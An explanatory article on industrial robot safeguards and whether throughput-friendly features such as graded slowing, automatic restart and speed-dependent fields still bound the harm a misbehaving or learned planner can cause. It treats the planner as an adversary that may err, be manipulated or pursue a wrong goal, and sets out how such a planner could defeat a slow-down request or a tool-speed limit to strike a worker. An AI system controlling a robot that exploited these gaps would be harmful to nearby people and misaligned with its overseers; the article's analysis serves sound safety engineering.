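# Whether throughput-friendly robot safeguards loosen the bound on a misbehaving planner

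## How planners, controllers and safety functions are layered in a robot

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm with a gripper or tool at its end. It handles, welds, paints or assembles things in workplaces closed to the public. A large one can kill a person in its way, so factories install safeguards such as fences, sensors that detect people and circuits that cut the power. A good safeguard stops the robot whatever its software commands, which limits the harm the software can do. This limit matters more now that learned models are replacing fixed scripts, because nobody can list in advance what a learned model will command.

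But stopping a robot reduces output, so engineers have devised safeguards that interrupt the work less. Some slow the arm before stopping it, some restart it without a person's help, and some switch off while a pallet passes through. Whether such a safeguard preserves the limit on a misbehaving planner depends a good deal on which part of the robot carries it out.

### From a command to a movement

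Suppose one robot stacks boxes on a pallet in a cell, which consists of the arm, its surroundings and its safeguards. The *planner* is the software that chooses the robot's goals and motions. It may be a short script, a program that searches for a collision-free path, or a learned model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In this cell, the planner might choose to carry the next box to the far corner of the pallet with the tool moving at 1.5 metres per second.

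Planners rarely drive the motors directly. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of learned control for jobs such as grinding and insertion, found that most of the learned systems output a target position, a target force or a setting for how stiffly the arm resists a push. They leave the motor torques to a lower-level controller.

In the pallet cell, this *motion controller* calculates the angle each joint needs at each instant. It sends the motor positions to the *drives*, the power electronics that feed the motors, and the drives adjust the current until the measured position matches the commanded one. The controller and drives execute a bad command as accurately as a good one, so the box goes to the far corner of the pallet even if a person is standing there.

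### The parts that can overrule the planner

A separate set of parts can stop the arm. *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), a manual by the large robot manufacturer ABB for its own safety system, describes one such arrangement. The motion controller sends each motor reference to the drives and, at the same time, to a *safety controller* inside the robot controller. The safety controller also receives the motor positions that the drives measure. It then makes two comparisons.

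One comparison checks the measured positions against the commanded ones. A gap larger than the permitted lag means something in the drive system has failed. This check does not protect against a bad planner, because a healthy drive that carries out a dangerous command passes it. The other comparison checks the arm's position and speed against limits, such as the boundary of a zone the tool must not enter. An authorised person enters those limits, and the installer validates the configuration and then locks it. If the arm crosses a limit, the safety controller can stop it, whatever command brought it there.

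The limit check is a *safety function*, a function of the machine whose failure would raise the risk of injury. A part is *safety-rated* if its makers have designed and assessed it to the reliability that safety standards require for such functions.

A robot cell needs to detect people as well as track the arm. ABB leaves detecting people to other equipment in the cell, such as light barriers, which normally signals the robot over a safety-rated connection. The brakes come last in the chain and clamp the joints when the drives lose power. An older ABB article on the same product line describes an automatic routine that tests the brakes periodically.

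| Part | What it does | Can the planner write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Motion controller | Turns targets into motor references | Yes, every command goes here |
| Drives and motors | Move the joints | Only through the motion controller |
| Laser scanner or light barrier | Detects people | No |
| Safety controller | Checks position and speed against limits and stops the arm | No, an authorised person sets the limits |
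| Brakes | Hold the joints when drive power is off | Not once the safety controller has cut the power |

Real systems separate these layers a little less cleanly. In ABB's design, the measured positions reach the safety controller through the main computer, which also calculates the motor references. The separation therefore assumes that the planner can send commands to that computer but cannot alter its software.

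The payload setting is another weakness. ABB's supervision needs it to be correct because the payload affects how much lag the safety controller should accept, but on many robots the task program sets it. Tool selection raises a similar problem on robots that swap tools, and for those ABB requires a safety-rated connection to supervise the selection.

Some behavior that looks like a safety function comes from the standard controller. Universal Robots makes smaller arms that often work near people. According to its *Safety Functions Table*, an arm that exceeds its force limit stops and then backs off slightly. The stop is a safety function, but the standard controller handles the backing off, which has no safety rating, so a designer cannot rely on it to release a trapped hand.

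### A worker walks past

The pallet cell can also have a laser scanner at floor level on its open side, where a worker walks by on the way to the storeroom. The scanner monitors a *protective field*, an area in which detecting a person triggers a stop. The field has to be deep enough for the arm to stop before the person reaches the arm. A formula for the separation distance gives the required depth.

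The stop that follows is a *protective stop*, which a safeguard triggers automatically, whereas a person triggers an *emergency stop* by pressing a button. After a protective stop, a Universal Robots arm keeps its drive power and planned path, so it can resume from where it halted. An emergency stop brings the arm to rest and then removes the power.

After a stop, the strictest arrangement keeps the arm still until somebody checks that the area is empty and presses a reset button. Three features relax this arrangement. *Graded slowing* reduces the robot's speed in steps or continuously as a person approaches, before any stop. *Automatic restart* lets the arm resume without human action once the protective field is clear. *Muting* temporarily and automatically suspends a safety function. It is usually used at the opening where finished pallets leave the cell. A light curtain (a row of beams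 that triggers a stop when something breaks one) guards this opening against people, and without muting, every outgoing pallet would stop the robot.

Manufacturers sell these features in combination. ABB's *Performing Safety Actions in Robot Cells* describes a robot that, if the risk assessment permits, slows to a very low, safety-limited speed when a person enters the cell and speeds up again when the person leaves. The sensors and the application's safety requirements determine whether someone has to acknowledge the restart.

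A made-up but plausible example shows the commercial case for automatic restart and graded slowing. Suppose people walking past the pallet cell stop it 40 times in an eight-hour shift, and each stop with a manual reset takes 45 seconds. The cell loses half an hour, about 6% of the shift. If automatic restart cuts each stop to 8 seconds, the total falls to a little over five minutes. Graded slowing saves more if most passers-by keep to the outer edge of the monitored area, where a slower arm need not stop at all. Needless stops also give people on the floor a reason to disable the safeguard.

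### How reliable a safety function has to be

Safety functions can also fail. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed, and engineers express the likelihood of such failures as a *probability of dangerous failure per hour*. ISO 13849-1 uses this probability, among other criteria, to sort safety functions into *performance levels* from a (weakest) to e (strongest). Level d, the usual level for robots, covers probabilities from one in ten million to one in a million per hour.

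Both ABB and Universal Robots build their safety functions to level d with a structure called category 3, in which no single fault may disable the function. In practice this means two channels that check each other. Where reasonably practicable, the system must also detect a fault by the next *demand*, the next time the function has to act. Universal Robots puts the probability of a dangerous failure in each function below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one in 600 years of continuous running.

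That figure covers the robot alone. The designer has to add the failure probabilities of the scanner and the logic that connects it. Assuming these total 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the figure for the complete protective stop in the pallet cell is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 380 years. A company running a thousand such cells around the clock should expect two or three a year. Each failure injures someone only if a person walks in while the arm is moving toward them, before anyone notices the fault.

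This sum has no term for the planner or for mistakes in setting up the cell. ABB warns against relying on a safety configuration for personal protection until someone has validated it on the actual robot.

In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main robot safety standard. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot as an incomplete machine and counts the control system and programming interface as part of the robot. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers the finished cell. The new edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots that share a workspace. Most of that specification's requirements went into Part 2, which now has annexes on separation distance and on limits for contact with the body.

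The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. Part 2 shows how much the application matters by contrasting a hot metal bolt with a box of paper tissues as payloads.

The old edition required reliability level d and category 3 for every safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition assigns each function a default level that a designer may change after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is level d for a protective stop and for the reduced-speed function, which must hold the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less. The default for the emergency stop is only level c.

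A year before the revised standard was published, KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two safety specialists at a maker of robot controls, described a further loosening. Under the revision, a safety function could omit the category 3 structure if its probability of dangerous failure stayed below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the specialists wondered whether single-channel safety systems would follow. The pallet cell's 3 × 10⁻⁷ is below that limit. In September 2026 the European Union listed the new edition as a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer who follows it can presume that its robots meet the safety requirements of EU machinery law that it covers.

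### What counts as a misbehaving planner

A *misbehaving planner* is one whose commands may be arbitrary. The planner may simply make an error. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how a planner can misread an instruction or a scene early in a task, with no visible effect until the robot touches something several steps later. Someone may also manipulate the planner with an instruction that leads to a harmful movement. Or the planner may competently pursue a wrong goal, for example because its training rewarded finished pallets and gave no weight to the people nearby.

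Learned planners often act unsafely through error alone. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 learned models on simulated household and tabletop tasks. It counted a run as unsafe if, for instance, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, the robot tilted a held object by more than 15 degrees, or it pushed a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28% of each model's runs were unsafe. In the kitchen scenes, 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule.

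More capable models were not safer on the benchmark. Five models attempted the same kitchen tasks from the same starting states, and their success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed around 50%. Training on the benchmark's safety labels raised one model's share of safe runs on a set of tabletop tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%. These figures are not injury rates, because the scenes contain no people and nudging a salt shaker counts as a violation.

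*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of the passing worker, with simulated human hands holding objects in the robot's way. The model with the best overall results, π0.5, finished without a violation in 51 to 59% of these trials, even though its training data consisted entirely of collision-free demonstrations. It collided in 10% of trials where the hands' postures and the objects they held were absent from the training data. Most of the remaining failures were harmless, with the arm stalling until time ran out or reaching for the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene had no collisions, so the collisions are due to the learned models rather than the task.

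The same benchmark is also relevant to manipulated input, because it measured how often two other models refused hazardous instructions. On the most deceptive set, one model refused 20% of the instructions and the other refused 36%.

A limit that the safety controller enforces applies equally to a mistaken planner, a deceived one and one with a bad goal, because all three act through the same interface and the same motor references move the arm in the same way. If the arm halts short of the worker for every command that the interface accepts, nobody has to work out which kind of planner sent it. The benchmark percentages do not carry over from one kind of planner to another, because they measure how often ordinary errors occur under test conditions. A planner with a wrong goal, or a person feeding it instructions, could concentrate the bad commands in the few seconds when someone is close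 to the arm.

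## What a worst case independent of the planner is

A *planner-independent worst case* is a limit on the harm that any command the planner could issue might do at any time, given stated assumptions about people and hardware. The limit must hold at all times because a misbehaving planner can choose when to issue a bad command.

### The definition

The definition uses three sets and one number. *U* is the set of all command sequences that the robot's interface accepts, however foolish. *H* is a stated set of human movements, such as walking toward the arm from any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second. *F* is a stated set of hardware faults, such as any single fault in the safety controller. *B* is an amount of harm. A safeguard sets a planner-independent worst case of B if:

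for every u in U, every h in H and every f in F, harm(u, h, f) ≤ B

Engineers can measure harm in whatever unit suits the robot. In the pallet cell, the measure can be the arm's speed when it touches someone, which the safeguard should keep at zero. For a small arm that works in contact with people, B might be a pressure on the skin.

This definition uses no probabilities and covers every combination of command and movement, including the one in which the arm swings outward just as the worker steps in.

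*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a limit of this kind for wheeled robots using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. Its model lets the robot brake at any time, but lets it accelerate along a new curve only if a distance check passes. The model doesn't otherwise restrict the choice of curve. Obstacles may move in any way up to a known top speed.

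The theorem establishes a property called *passive safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is standing still. The proof covers a family of planners, including ones that nobody has written yet, as long as something enforces the distance check. The proof also requires a maximum reaction time, because without one the control software might never run.

### Replacing the planner with an adversary

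A claimed limit is independent of the planner if B stays the same when an adversary replaces the planner and H and F are unchanged. The adversary knows where everybody is and can write anything the planner can write, at any time, including joint targets, speeds, gripper commands and any settings or requests that reach the safety controller. If B rises, the original figure depended on the planner behaving well.

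Some entries on the list do not look like commands, such as the payload setting on robots where the task program controls it. An adversary could report an empty gripper while the arm carries a 20-kilogram box. Any stopping distance that relies on the reported payload would then be wrong.

The adversary cannot rewrite the safety controller's limits, because the planner cannot. If the planner turns out to have that access, perhaps through a shared password, then the adversary can rewrite the limits too.

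H and F need the same scrutiny, because the planner can affect both. It can wear out the brakes by demanding a lot of hard braking, and it can make a passer-by jump by causing a box to crash to the floor. The two sets have to include whatever the planner can bring about, or the limit still depends on the planner's behaviour.

### How severe and how often

B limits the severity of a single event, not how often events happen, and a safeguard can limit one without limiting the other. For instance, *power and force limiting* keeps a robot arm's contact force, pressure or energy low enough that touching a person does not injure them. A misbehaving planner could still make the arm tap somebody a thousand times in a shift.

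The protective stop in the pallet cell has the opposite weakness. It fails dangerously only about once in 380 years of running, but a large arm can then kill someone. This failure is outside F, so the limit of zero does not cover it. The failure probability measures how often the cell is unprotected in this way.

An estimate of injuries would normally allow for the chance that the arm is busy elsewhere when somebody walks in. An adversary would always send the arm toward the person, so the estimate must drop this allowance. With 40 people crossing the field in an eight-hour shift, someone walks in every 12 minutes on average, and an unnoticed fault would soon hurt somebody. The rate at which faults lead to a first injury is then close to the failure rate, and cannot exceed it unless the planner can cause the fault.

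### How far away the stop must begin

The limit of zero depends on starting the stop early enough. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes this method, *speed and separation monitoring*, as stopping the robot before a human can reach it. The *separation distance* is the distance at which the stop must begin. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact formula for this distance, which is easy to derive from the movements involved.

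Suppose the tool is moving at speed v toward a person who is walking toward it at speed v_h, and the scanner has just detected the person. The tool keeps moving at speed v for a reaction time t_r, while the scanner and safety logic respond and the brakes engage, so it covers a distance of v·t_r.

The arm then brakes with a constant deceleration a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The person keeps walking throughout and covers v_h(t_r + v/a). An allowance C is added for the scanner's measurement error and for any part of the body that gets past the edge of the field before the scanner reacts. The field must therefore have a depth R of at least:

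R = v·t_r + v_h(t_r + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

In the pallet cell, let the arm's top speed be 2.0 metres per second, the reaction time 0.1 seconds, the deceleration 5 metres per second squared and the allowance 0.2 metres. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second.

| Term | What it covers | Arm at 2.0 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| v·t_r | Arm's movement before braking | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
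| v_h(t_r + v/a) | Person's walk until the arm stops | 0.80 m | 0.32 m |
| v²/(2a) | Arm's movement while braking | 0.40 m | 0.025 m |
| C | Measurement error and reach | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| R | Separation distance | 1.60 m | about 0.60 m |

When the arm moves at full speed, the person's walking accounts for half of the distance. Slowing the arm to a quarter of that speed cuts the distance by almost two thirds, which makes graded slowing attractive in a crowded factory.

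Most of these values are realistic. For the arm in *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the reaction time was 0.1 seconds and the stopping time was 0.43 seconds, so the person's share of the distance was 0.85 metres. Bajrami and colleagues report a safety distance of 1.744 metres for a cell in production.

The human speeds also agree with the current edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards. The standard uses 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for reaching with the arms, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than half a metre, a designer may use the lower speed instead, as long as the final distance is at least half a metre. The pallet cell meets this condition at both arm speeds, since the higher human speed gives about 0.68 metres even with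 the slow arm.

The allowance C is the least realistic number in the example, because people can lean over a scanner field near the floor. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, gives 1.2 metres for a person bending and reaching over a horizontal field with an outstretched arm, depending on the field's height. With that figure, the pallet cell would need a field 2.6 metres deep at full speed.

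Better sensors can reduce the allowance. For a sensor that monitors a three-dimensional zone, DGUV gives a reaching distance of 0.388 metres if the sensor can detect a person's arm from the elbow upward, and 0.85 metres if it cannot reliably detect an arm at all. The example keeps 0.2 metres for simplicity. C adds the same distance at every robot arm speed, so it does not affect the difference in metres between a fast robot arm and a slow one.

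The simplified formula also assumes that the planner won't accelerate the robot during the reaction time, because it treats the robot's speed as constant over that period (*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2021). A misbehaving planner could break that assumption. Mitsch and colleagues instead assume the hardest possible acceleration until braking starts, and Pilz lists a term for potential acceleration in the current ISO 13855 formula for moving hazards.

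This matters when the arm is moving slowly. Suppose the pallet robot can accelerate as hard as it brakes. If it is moving at 0.5 metres per second when the scanner detects someone, it can reach 1.0 metre per second before the brakes engage, which increases the separation distance from 0.6 metres to 0.86. At full speed the distance stays at 1.6 metres, provided the hardware cannot exceed 2.0 metres per second.

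The adversary test distinguishes two versions of the cell. In one, the field is always 1.6 metres deep. No command makes the arm go faster than 2.0 metres per second, so B stays at zero. In the other, the field shrinks to 0.6 metres whenever the program commands 0.5 metres per second, and only the program holds the arm to that speed. An adversary can therefore run the arm at 2.0 metres per second with the small field active. If the person's reach uses up the allowance C, the arm hits them about a tenth of a second after detection, still moving at almost full speed. The small field is defensible only if a safety function limits the arm's speed, which requires measuring that speed accurately.

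### Whether the scanner detects the person and the stop acts

The strictest version of the safeguard is a full stop on a fixed field. The argument for it has five premises:

- The scanner detects anyone who enters the field.
- The stop then acts.
- The arm halts within the distance that engineers measured.
- The person moves no faster than they assumed.
- A stopped robot is safe.

If all of them hold, no command can hurt the person.

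A scanner that works perfectly can still miss someone who crawls under its detection zone. DGUV describes a trial in which 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over tried to crawl under an invisible zone. With the zone 300 millimetres above the floor, 41 of them got through. At 250 millimetres, 30 of 41 did, and at 200 millimetres only one did. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed the 300-millimetre gap. The current edition sets a maximum of 200 millimetres for sensors that only detect whole-body access, unless a risk assessment shows that 300 is enough.

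Gaps at the side are also a problem. When ten adults tried to squeeze between a wall and a detection zone, they needed about as much room as crawling underneath takes. The designer is responsible for such gaps, and no planner can widen them. But if H includes people who crawl, the limit for a cell with a 300-millimetre gap is not zero, even if the robot runs only the simplest script.

Whether the stop acts depends partly on reliability, which the failure probability covers, and partly on wiring. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe this kind of monitoring as done by external observer systems built into the cell. This keeps detection out of the planner's reach, but the planner could still block the stop if the signal passed through software it could alter. The whole path from the scanner to the brakes therefore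 has to be free of such software.

### How much the stopping distance varies

The formula uses a single value for deceleration, but a real arm's deceleration varies with its load. The same braking force takes longer to stop a heavier load because it has more momentum. Bajrami and colleagues point out that for arms with large payloads, the drive train and the permissible load on the fixture and workpiece limit how quickly the arm can decelerate.

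Pose matters for a similar reason. An arm at full stretch has more rotational inertia than a folded one, so the same braking torque slows it less quickly. Its tool also travels further for each degree the joint turns.

Brakes also weaken as they wear. The current ISO 13855 formula includes a supplement for this, which DGUV lists under moving machinery such as vehicles. For a fixed arm, the designer has to get the same protection from conservative measurements and regular brake tests. According to Pilz, ISO 13855 requires using the highest of ten response-time measurements, but ten stops with new brakes don't show what condition the brakes will be in after three years.

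A modest loss of braking is enough to break the limit. If the pallet robot's deceleration falls from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the separation distance at full speed grows from 1.6 to 1.86 metres. With the field still set to 1.6 metres, the arm could be moving at about 0.55 metres per second when it reaches the person.

Several small losses can also add up. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which slower reaction, weaker braking and sensor uncertainty together add 0.956 metres to the original distance, increasing it by half to about 2.86 metres.

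The planner chooses the arm's pose and which box to lift, so the bound must use the lowest deceleration over every pose the arm can reach and every load the gripper can hold, with brakes as worn as the inspection schedule allows. Mitsch and colleagues use a minimum braking power in their proof for the same reason. A stopping test with an empty, folded arm measures something close to the best case.

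### How fast people move

The assumed walking speed has limits. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 or over. It describes its speeds as proven in practice, and DGUV's laboratory trials supported them for ordinary assembly work.

A person jogging into the pallet cell at 3 metres per second would be outside those assumptions. With a 1.6-metre field, they could collide with the arm while it was still moving at 1 metre per second. Protecting them would take a field 2.3 metres deep. Site rules and obstacles can make running rare, but that depends on the factory, so somebody has to check it.

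The worst case cannot depend on a well-behaved planner happening to have the arm on the far side of the pallet when the jogger comes in. If H includes running, either the field has to be larger or the arm has to be slower.

### Whether a stopped robot is safe

The remaining premise is that nothing bad happens once the arm has stopped, which can be false when the arm is carrying a load. ISO 13855 does not cover ejected materials, mechanical failure or falling objects, so a correct separation distance does not protect people from a thrown box.

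Suppose the pallet robot releases a box at a height of 1.5 metres while the tool is moving outward at 2.0 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, the box falls for about 0.55 seconds and travels 1.1 metres outward before it lands. A worker who entered the field as the box left the gripper would have walked almost 0.9 metres by then and could be in the box's path, even though the arm stops as designed.

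The planner normally controls the gripper, so the adversary test catches this case. B rises above zero unless the designer adds a safeguard, such as a barrier that contains the box or a safety function that blocks the release command while the arm is moving fast. The gripper also has to hold its load when the power fails, because a suction gripper that loses its vacuum will drop a box without any command.

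A robot can also stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it, and passive safety, as Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge, allows this. They therefore proved a stronger property, *passive friendly safety*, which leaves the other party room to stop. The extra distance is V²/(2b) + τV, where V is the vehicle's speed, b its braking deceleration and τ its reaction time. For a forklift moving at 3 metres per second, with a one-second reaction time and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the extra distance is 4.5 metres. The extra distance matters more for a mobile robot than for a bolted-down arm, although an arm stretched across a walkway can cause the same problem.

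The premise fails most clearly for robots that have to balance. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture, so if a safeguard cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person the safeguard was meant to protect. A falling robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone about 1.7 metres away, which is more than the whole separation distance in the pallet example.

Standards for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability are still in progress. When the work was proposed, BSI, the British standards body, said that no existing ISO standard addressed these robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when they move around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines.

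The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that could become unstable without power. It was a committee draft in mid-2026, with a consultation under way. Requirements for complete applications will follow in a separate part. Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, an account by a company in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so the standard should appear around mid-2028.

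Until then, a designer has to replace the premise with one that is true of the robot. People could stay farther away than the robot can fall, or the robot could lower itself to the ground before the power goes off. To lower itself, the robot needs working motors and balance software. That software then becomes part of the safety function, so it must meet the same reliability requirements as the rest, and the planner must not be able to write to it.

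Every hard stop therefore gives a limit that depends on assumptions about floor gaps, brake wear, walking speeds and what happens to the load, but not about which commands the planner will choose. The designer does need to know everything the planner can write to, and has to assume the worst value for each. If the company later replaces the pallet cell's script with a learned model, it has to check that the model uses the same interface, arm and gripper, and that the brakes still stop the arm in time, but it doesn't have to show that the model will choose safe commands.

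## Graded slowing and whether the robot obeys it

Graded slowing lets people come closer to the arm before it has to stop. Solving the separation formula for speed instead of distance gives the highest safe speed at each distance from a person. In the pallet cell, that speed is 2.0 metres per second at 1.6 metres, about 1.2 at 1 metre and 0.5 at 0.6 metres. At 0.36 metres the arm has to be still.

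The shorter distances are safe only while the arm moves that slowly, and the planner normally chooses the speed. The designer therefore has to decide which part of the robot enforces the speed limit.

### What holds the arm to a lower speed

The simplest design is a *slow-down request*. A sensor detects a person in an outer zone and signals the ordinary controller, which reduces the arm's speed. No other part checks that the arm has slowed.

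In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, one layer of software plans a path that the arm could follow at full speed, and a second layer requests the largest fraction of that speed that satisfies the distance rule in ISO/TS 15066. The second layer counts only movement toward the person, so an arm swinging away need not slow down. If the fraction falls too low, this layer requests a new path.

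This design still slows a bad path, because the path has to pass through the scaling layer. But the scaling layer is ordinary software too. If it fails, or if the planner can send commands around it, nothing else limits the speed.

*Monitored speed* adds a safety function that measures the arm's actual speed and stops the arm if that speed exceeds a limit. The ordinary controller still slows the arm, but the worker's safety no longer depends on it doing so.

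A *speed-dependent field* works without a request. The safety controller measures the robot's speed and selects a protective field deep enough for that speed, so the field is shallower when the robot moves slowly. A well-behaved planner will slow the robot near people to avoid triggering a stop. If it doesn't, the robot stops more often.

| Design | What the safety functions check | If the planner keeps the arm at 2.0 m/s |
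|---|---|---|
| Slow-down request | Whether someone is in the stop field | The arm approaches the person with a field that is too small |
| Monitored speed | The same, plus actual speed against a limit | The arm stops when the time allowed for slowing runs out |
| Speed-dependent field | The same, with actual speed determining the field | The field keeps its full depth |

If an adversary replaces the planner, B rises only in the cell that relies on a slow-down request.

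### An arm that ignores the request

Suppose the pallet cell has the 0.6-metre stop field and an outer zone that signals the arm to slow to 0.5 metres per second. If a worker enters the outer zone but the arm stays at 2.0 metres per second, the stop field is 1 metre too short for that speed.

The worker and the arm close 0.36 of the 0.6 metres between them during the 0.1-second reaction time. The brakes then act for only 0.07 seconds before contact, when the arm is still moving at about 1.7 metres per second. This is the favourable case, in which the worker's reach has not used up the allowance C.

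Slowing only partway is not enough either. If the arm slows to 1.0 metre per second instead of 0.5, it makes contact at between 0.2 and 0.7 metres per second, again depending on the worker's reach.

Slowing can fail even without a hostile planner. A task program might set the speed back to 100% at the start of each cycle, or the ordinary network might drop the message telling the robot to slow down.

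A slow-down request is harmless if safety doesn't depend on it. The designer can leave the stop field at 1.6 metres and add a zone outside it where the arm is asked to slow. The arm then usually stops more gently, and if the request fails, the field is still deep enough to stop the arm from full speed. But this design loses the main benefit of graded slowing, because the arm still stops when a person is 1 metre away.

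### Allowing time to slow down

Monitoring the arm's speed makes the smaller stop field defensible but requires extra space elsewhere. The arm cannot slow down instantly, so the safety function has to wait before checking its speed. The pallet arm takes 0.3 seconds to brake from 2.0 to 0.5 metres per second, and the reaction time adds 0.1 seconds, so a grace period of 0.5 seconds is reasonable.

An adversary would spend the whole grace period at full speed. The arm and the worker would approach each other by:

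(2.0 + 1.6) × 0.5 = 1.8 metres

The safety function would then stop the arm, and a stop from full speed needs the usual 1.6 metres. The slow-down zone therefore has to begin 3.4 metres from the arm. The inner stop field also needs the 0.86 metres that allow for the arm accelerating before the monitor can react.

Graded slowing raises the pallet cell's throughput when people come between 0.86 and 1.6 metres from the arm, because the arm only slows where a fixed field would have stopped it. It lowers throughput when they pass between 1.6 and 3.4 metres away, because a fixed field would not have slowed the arm at all. If the route to the storeroom runs 2 metres from the arm, the cell would be better off without graded slowing.

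Each tenth of a second cut from the grace period reduces the room needed by 0.36 metres. A monitor that checks whether the arm is braking hard enough, instead of waiting for a fixed time, would detect inadequate braking sooner and also need less room.

The extra safety function can fail too. Universal Robots gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as the upper limit on the probability of dangerous failure for each of its own safety functions. If the extra function has that probability, the total for the pallet cell rises from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or from one dangerous failure in about 380 years to one in about 240. Most of the added failures would do no harm with a well-behaved planner, because it would slow the arm anyway. A misbehaving planner might not slow the arm, so the bound has to include all of them.

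The *sBot Speed CIP* manual (SICK, 2023) describes a commercial version of monitored speed that SICK, a sensor maker, built for FANUC robots. When someone enters the outer field, the robot controller cuts its speed setting, to 10% in the manual's example. One second later, a safety function begins checking the arm's speed and stops the arm if it exceeds 0.4 metres per second. When someone enters the stop field, the controller brings the arm to rest, and one second later the safety function checks that it is standing still.

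SICK includes both delays when it sizes the fields. It measures from the edge of the hazardous area instead of from the moving arm, so each second of delay adds only the 1.6 metres a person could walk. The stop field also needs 1.08 metres for a person reaching over a scanner beam 300 millimetres above the floor, and 0.065 metres for the scanner's tolerance, so it extends more than 2.7 metres from the hazardous area. The outer field must begin almost 1.7 metres beyond that. The total is 4.4 metres before the designer adds the response times of the scanner and the robot, though a shorter delay would reduce it.

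Many factories don't have that much floor to spare. SICK lets the designer shrink the outer field, provided the stop field is large enough for the robot's maximum speed, because the arm may not have slowed by the time somebody reaches the stop field. The robot then stops earlier and more often, which according to the manual affects availability but not safety. If the designer shrank the outer field but kept a stop field sized for a slow arm, the stop field would again be a metre too short.

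### Which speed the monitor measures

Monitored speed and speed-dependent fields both need a trustworthy speed measurement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that a robot's commanded, reported and actual speeds can all differ. The reported speed lagged by about 220 milliseconds, and the reported speed of the tool point could be zero while the arm was moving.

The delay is dangerous when the arm accelerates, because the reported speed is then too low. It does no harm while the arm is slowing down, since the reported speed is then too high. The pallet arm can gain 1.1 metres per second in 220 milliseconds, so an arm with a reported speed of 0.5 metres per second may be moving at 1.6. At that speed it needs almost 1.3 metres to stop, even if it accelerates no further, but the field meant for 0.5 metres per second allows only 0.6 metres.

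A monitor that relied on such reports would also be 0.22 seconds late in detecting an arm that had not slowed as commanded. Allowing for this delay would extend the pallet cell's slow-down zone by another 0.8 metres, to 4.2 metres. A safety function should therefore calculate the arm's speed from the motor positions, received over a safety-rated path with a known delay, rather than rely on the status messages the controller sends to other software.

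The zero reading at the tool point is a separate problem that faster measurement would not solve. An arm can pivot around its tool, so that the tip stays still while the elbow swings. A limit on tool speed allows this movement, and an adversary could use it to hit someone standing beside the arm. The monitor has to cover every part of the arm that can reach a person. For any part it does not cover, the designer has to assume the highest speed the joints can produce.

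### Fields that grow with speed

Speed-dependent fields are common on mobile robots, which meet people all day and could hardly work if they always used a field deep enough for top speed. The MiR250, a low, flat vehicle that carries loads around factories, has a maximum speed of 2.0 metres per second and a payload of 250 kilograms, according to its manufacturer (MiR, 2024).

According to MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection*, the robot has several predefined protective fields, which are larger when it drives faster or carries a load and bend in the direction it is turning. The robot calculates its speed from encoders, which track the rotation of the motors. It stops if its scanners detect an obstacle wider than about 70 millimetres in the active field.

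The planner can choose any speed. If it drives fast down a busy aisle, people keep entering the long field and the robot keeps stopping, which wastes time but keeps the robot from hitting them.

This protection depends on more safety functions than a fixed field would. MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists a probability of dangerous failure of 4.01 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for choosing the field and 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for detecting people, both at performance level d. A failure of either can leave somebody unprotected, so their combined probability is as much as 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 100 years of continuous running. For detection alone, it would be one in about 155 years. The combined figure may be a little pessimistic, since the two functions could share parts.

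A separate overspeed function cuts the power and applies spring-loaded brakes if the robot exceeds its permitted speed. Without it, even the largest field might be too small. MiR rates this function at level c, one step weaker than the others.

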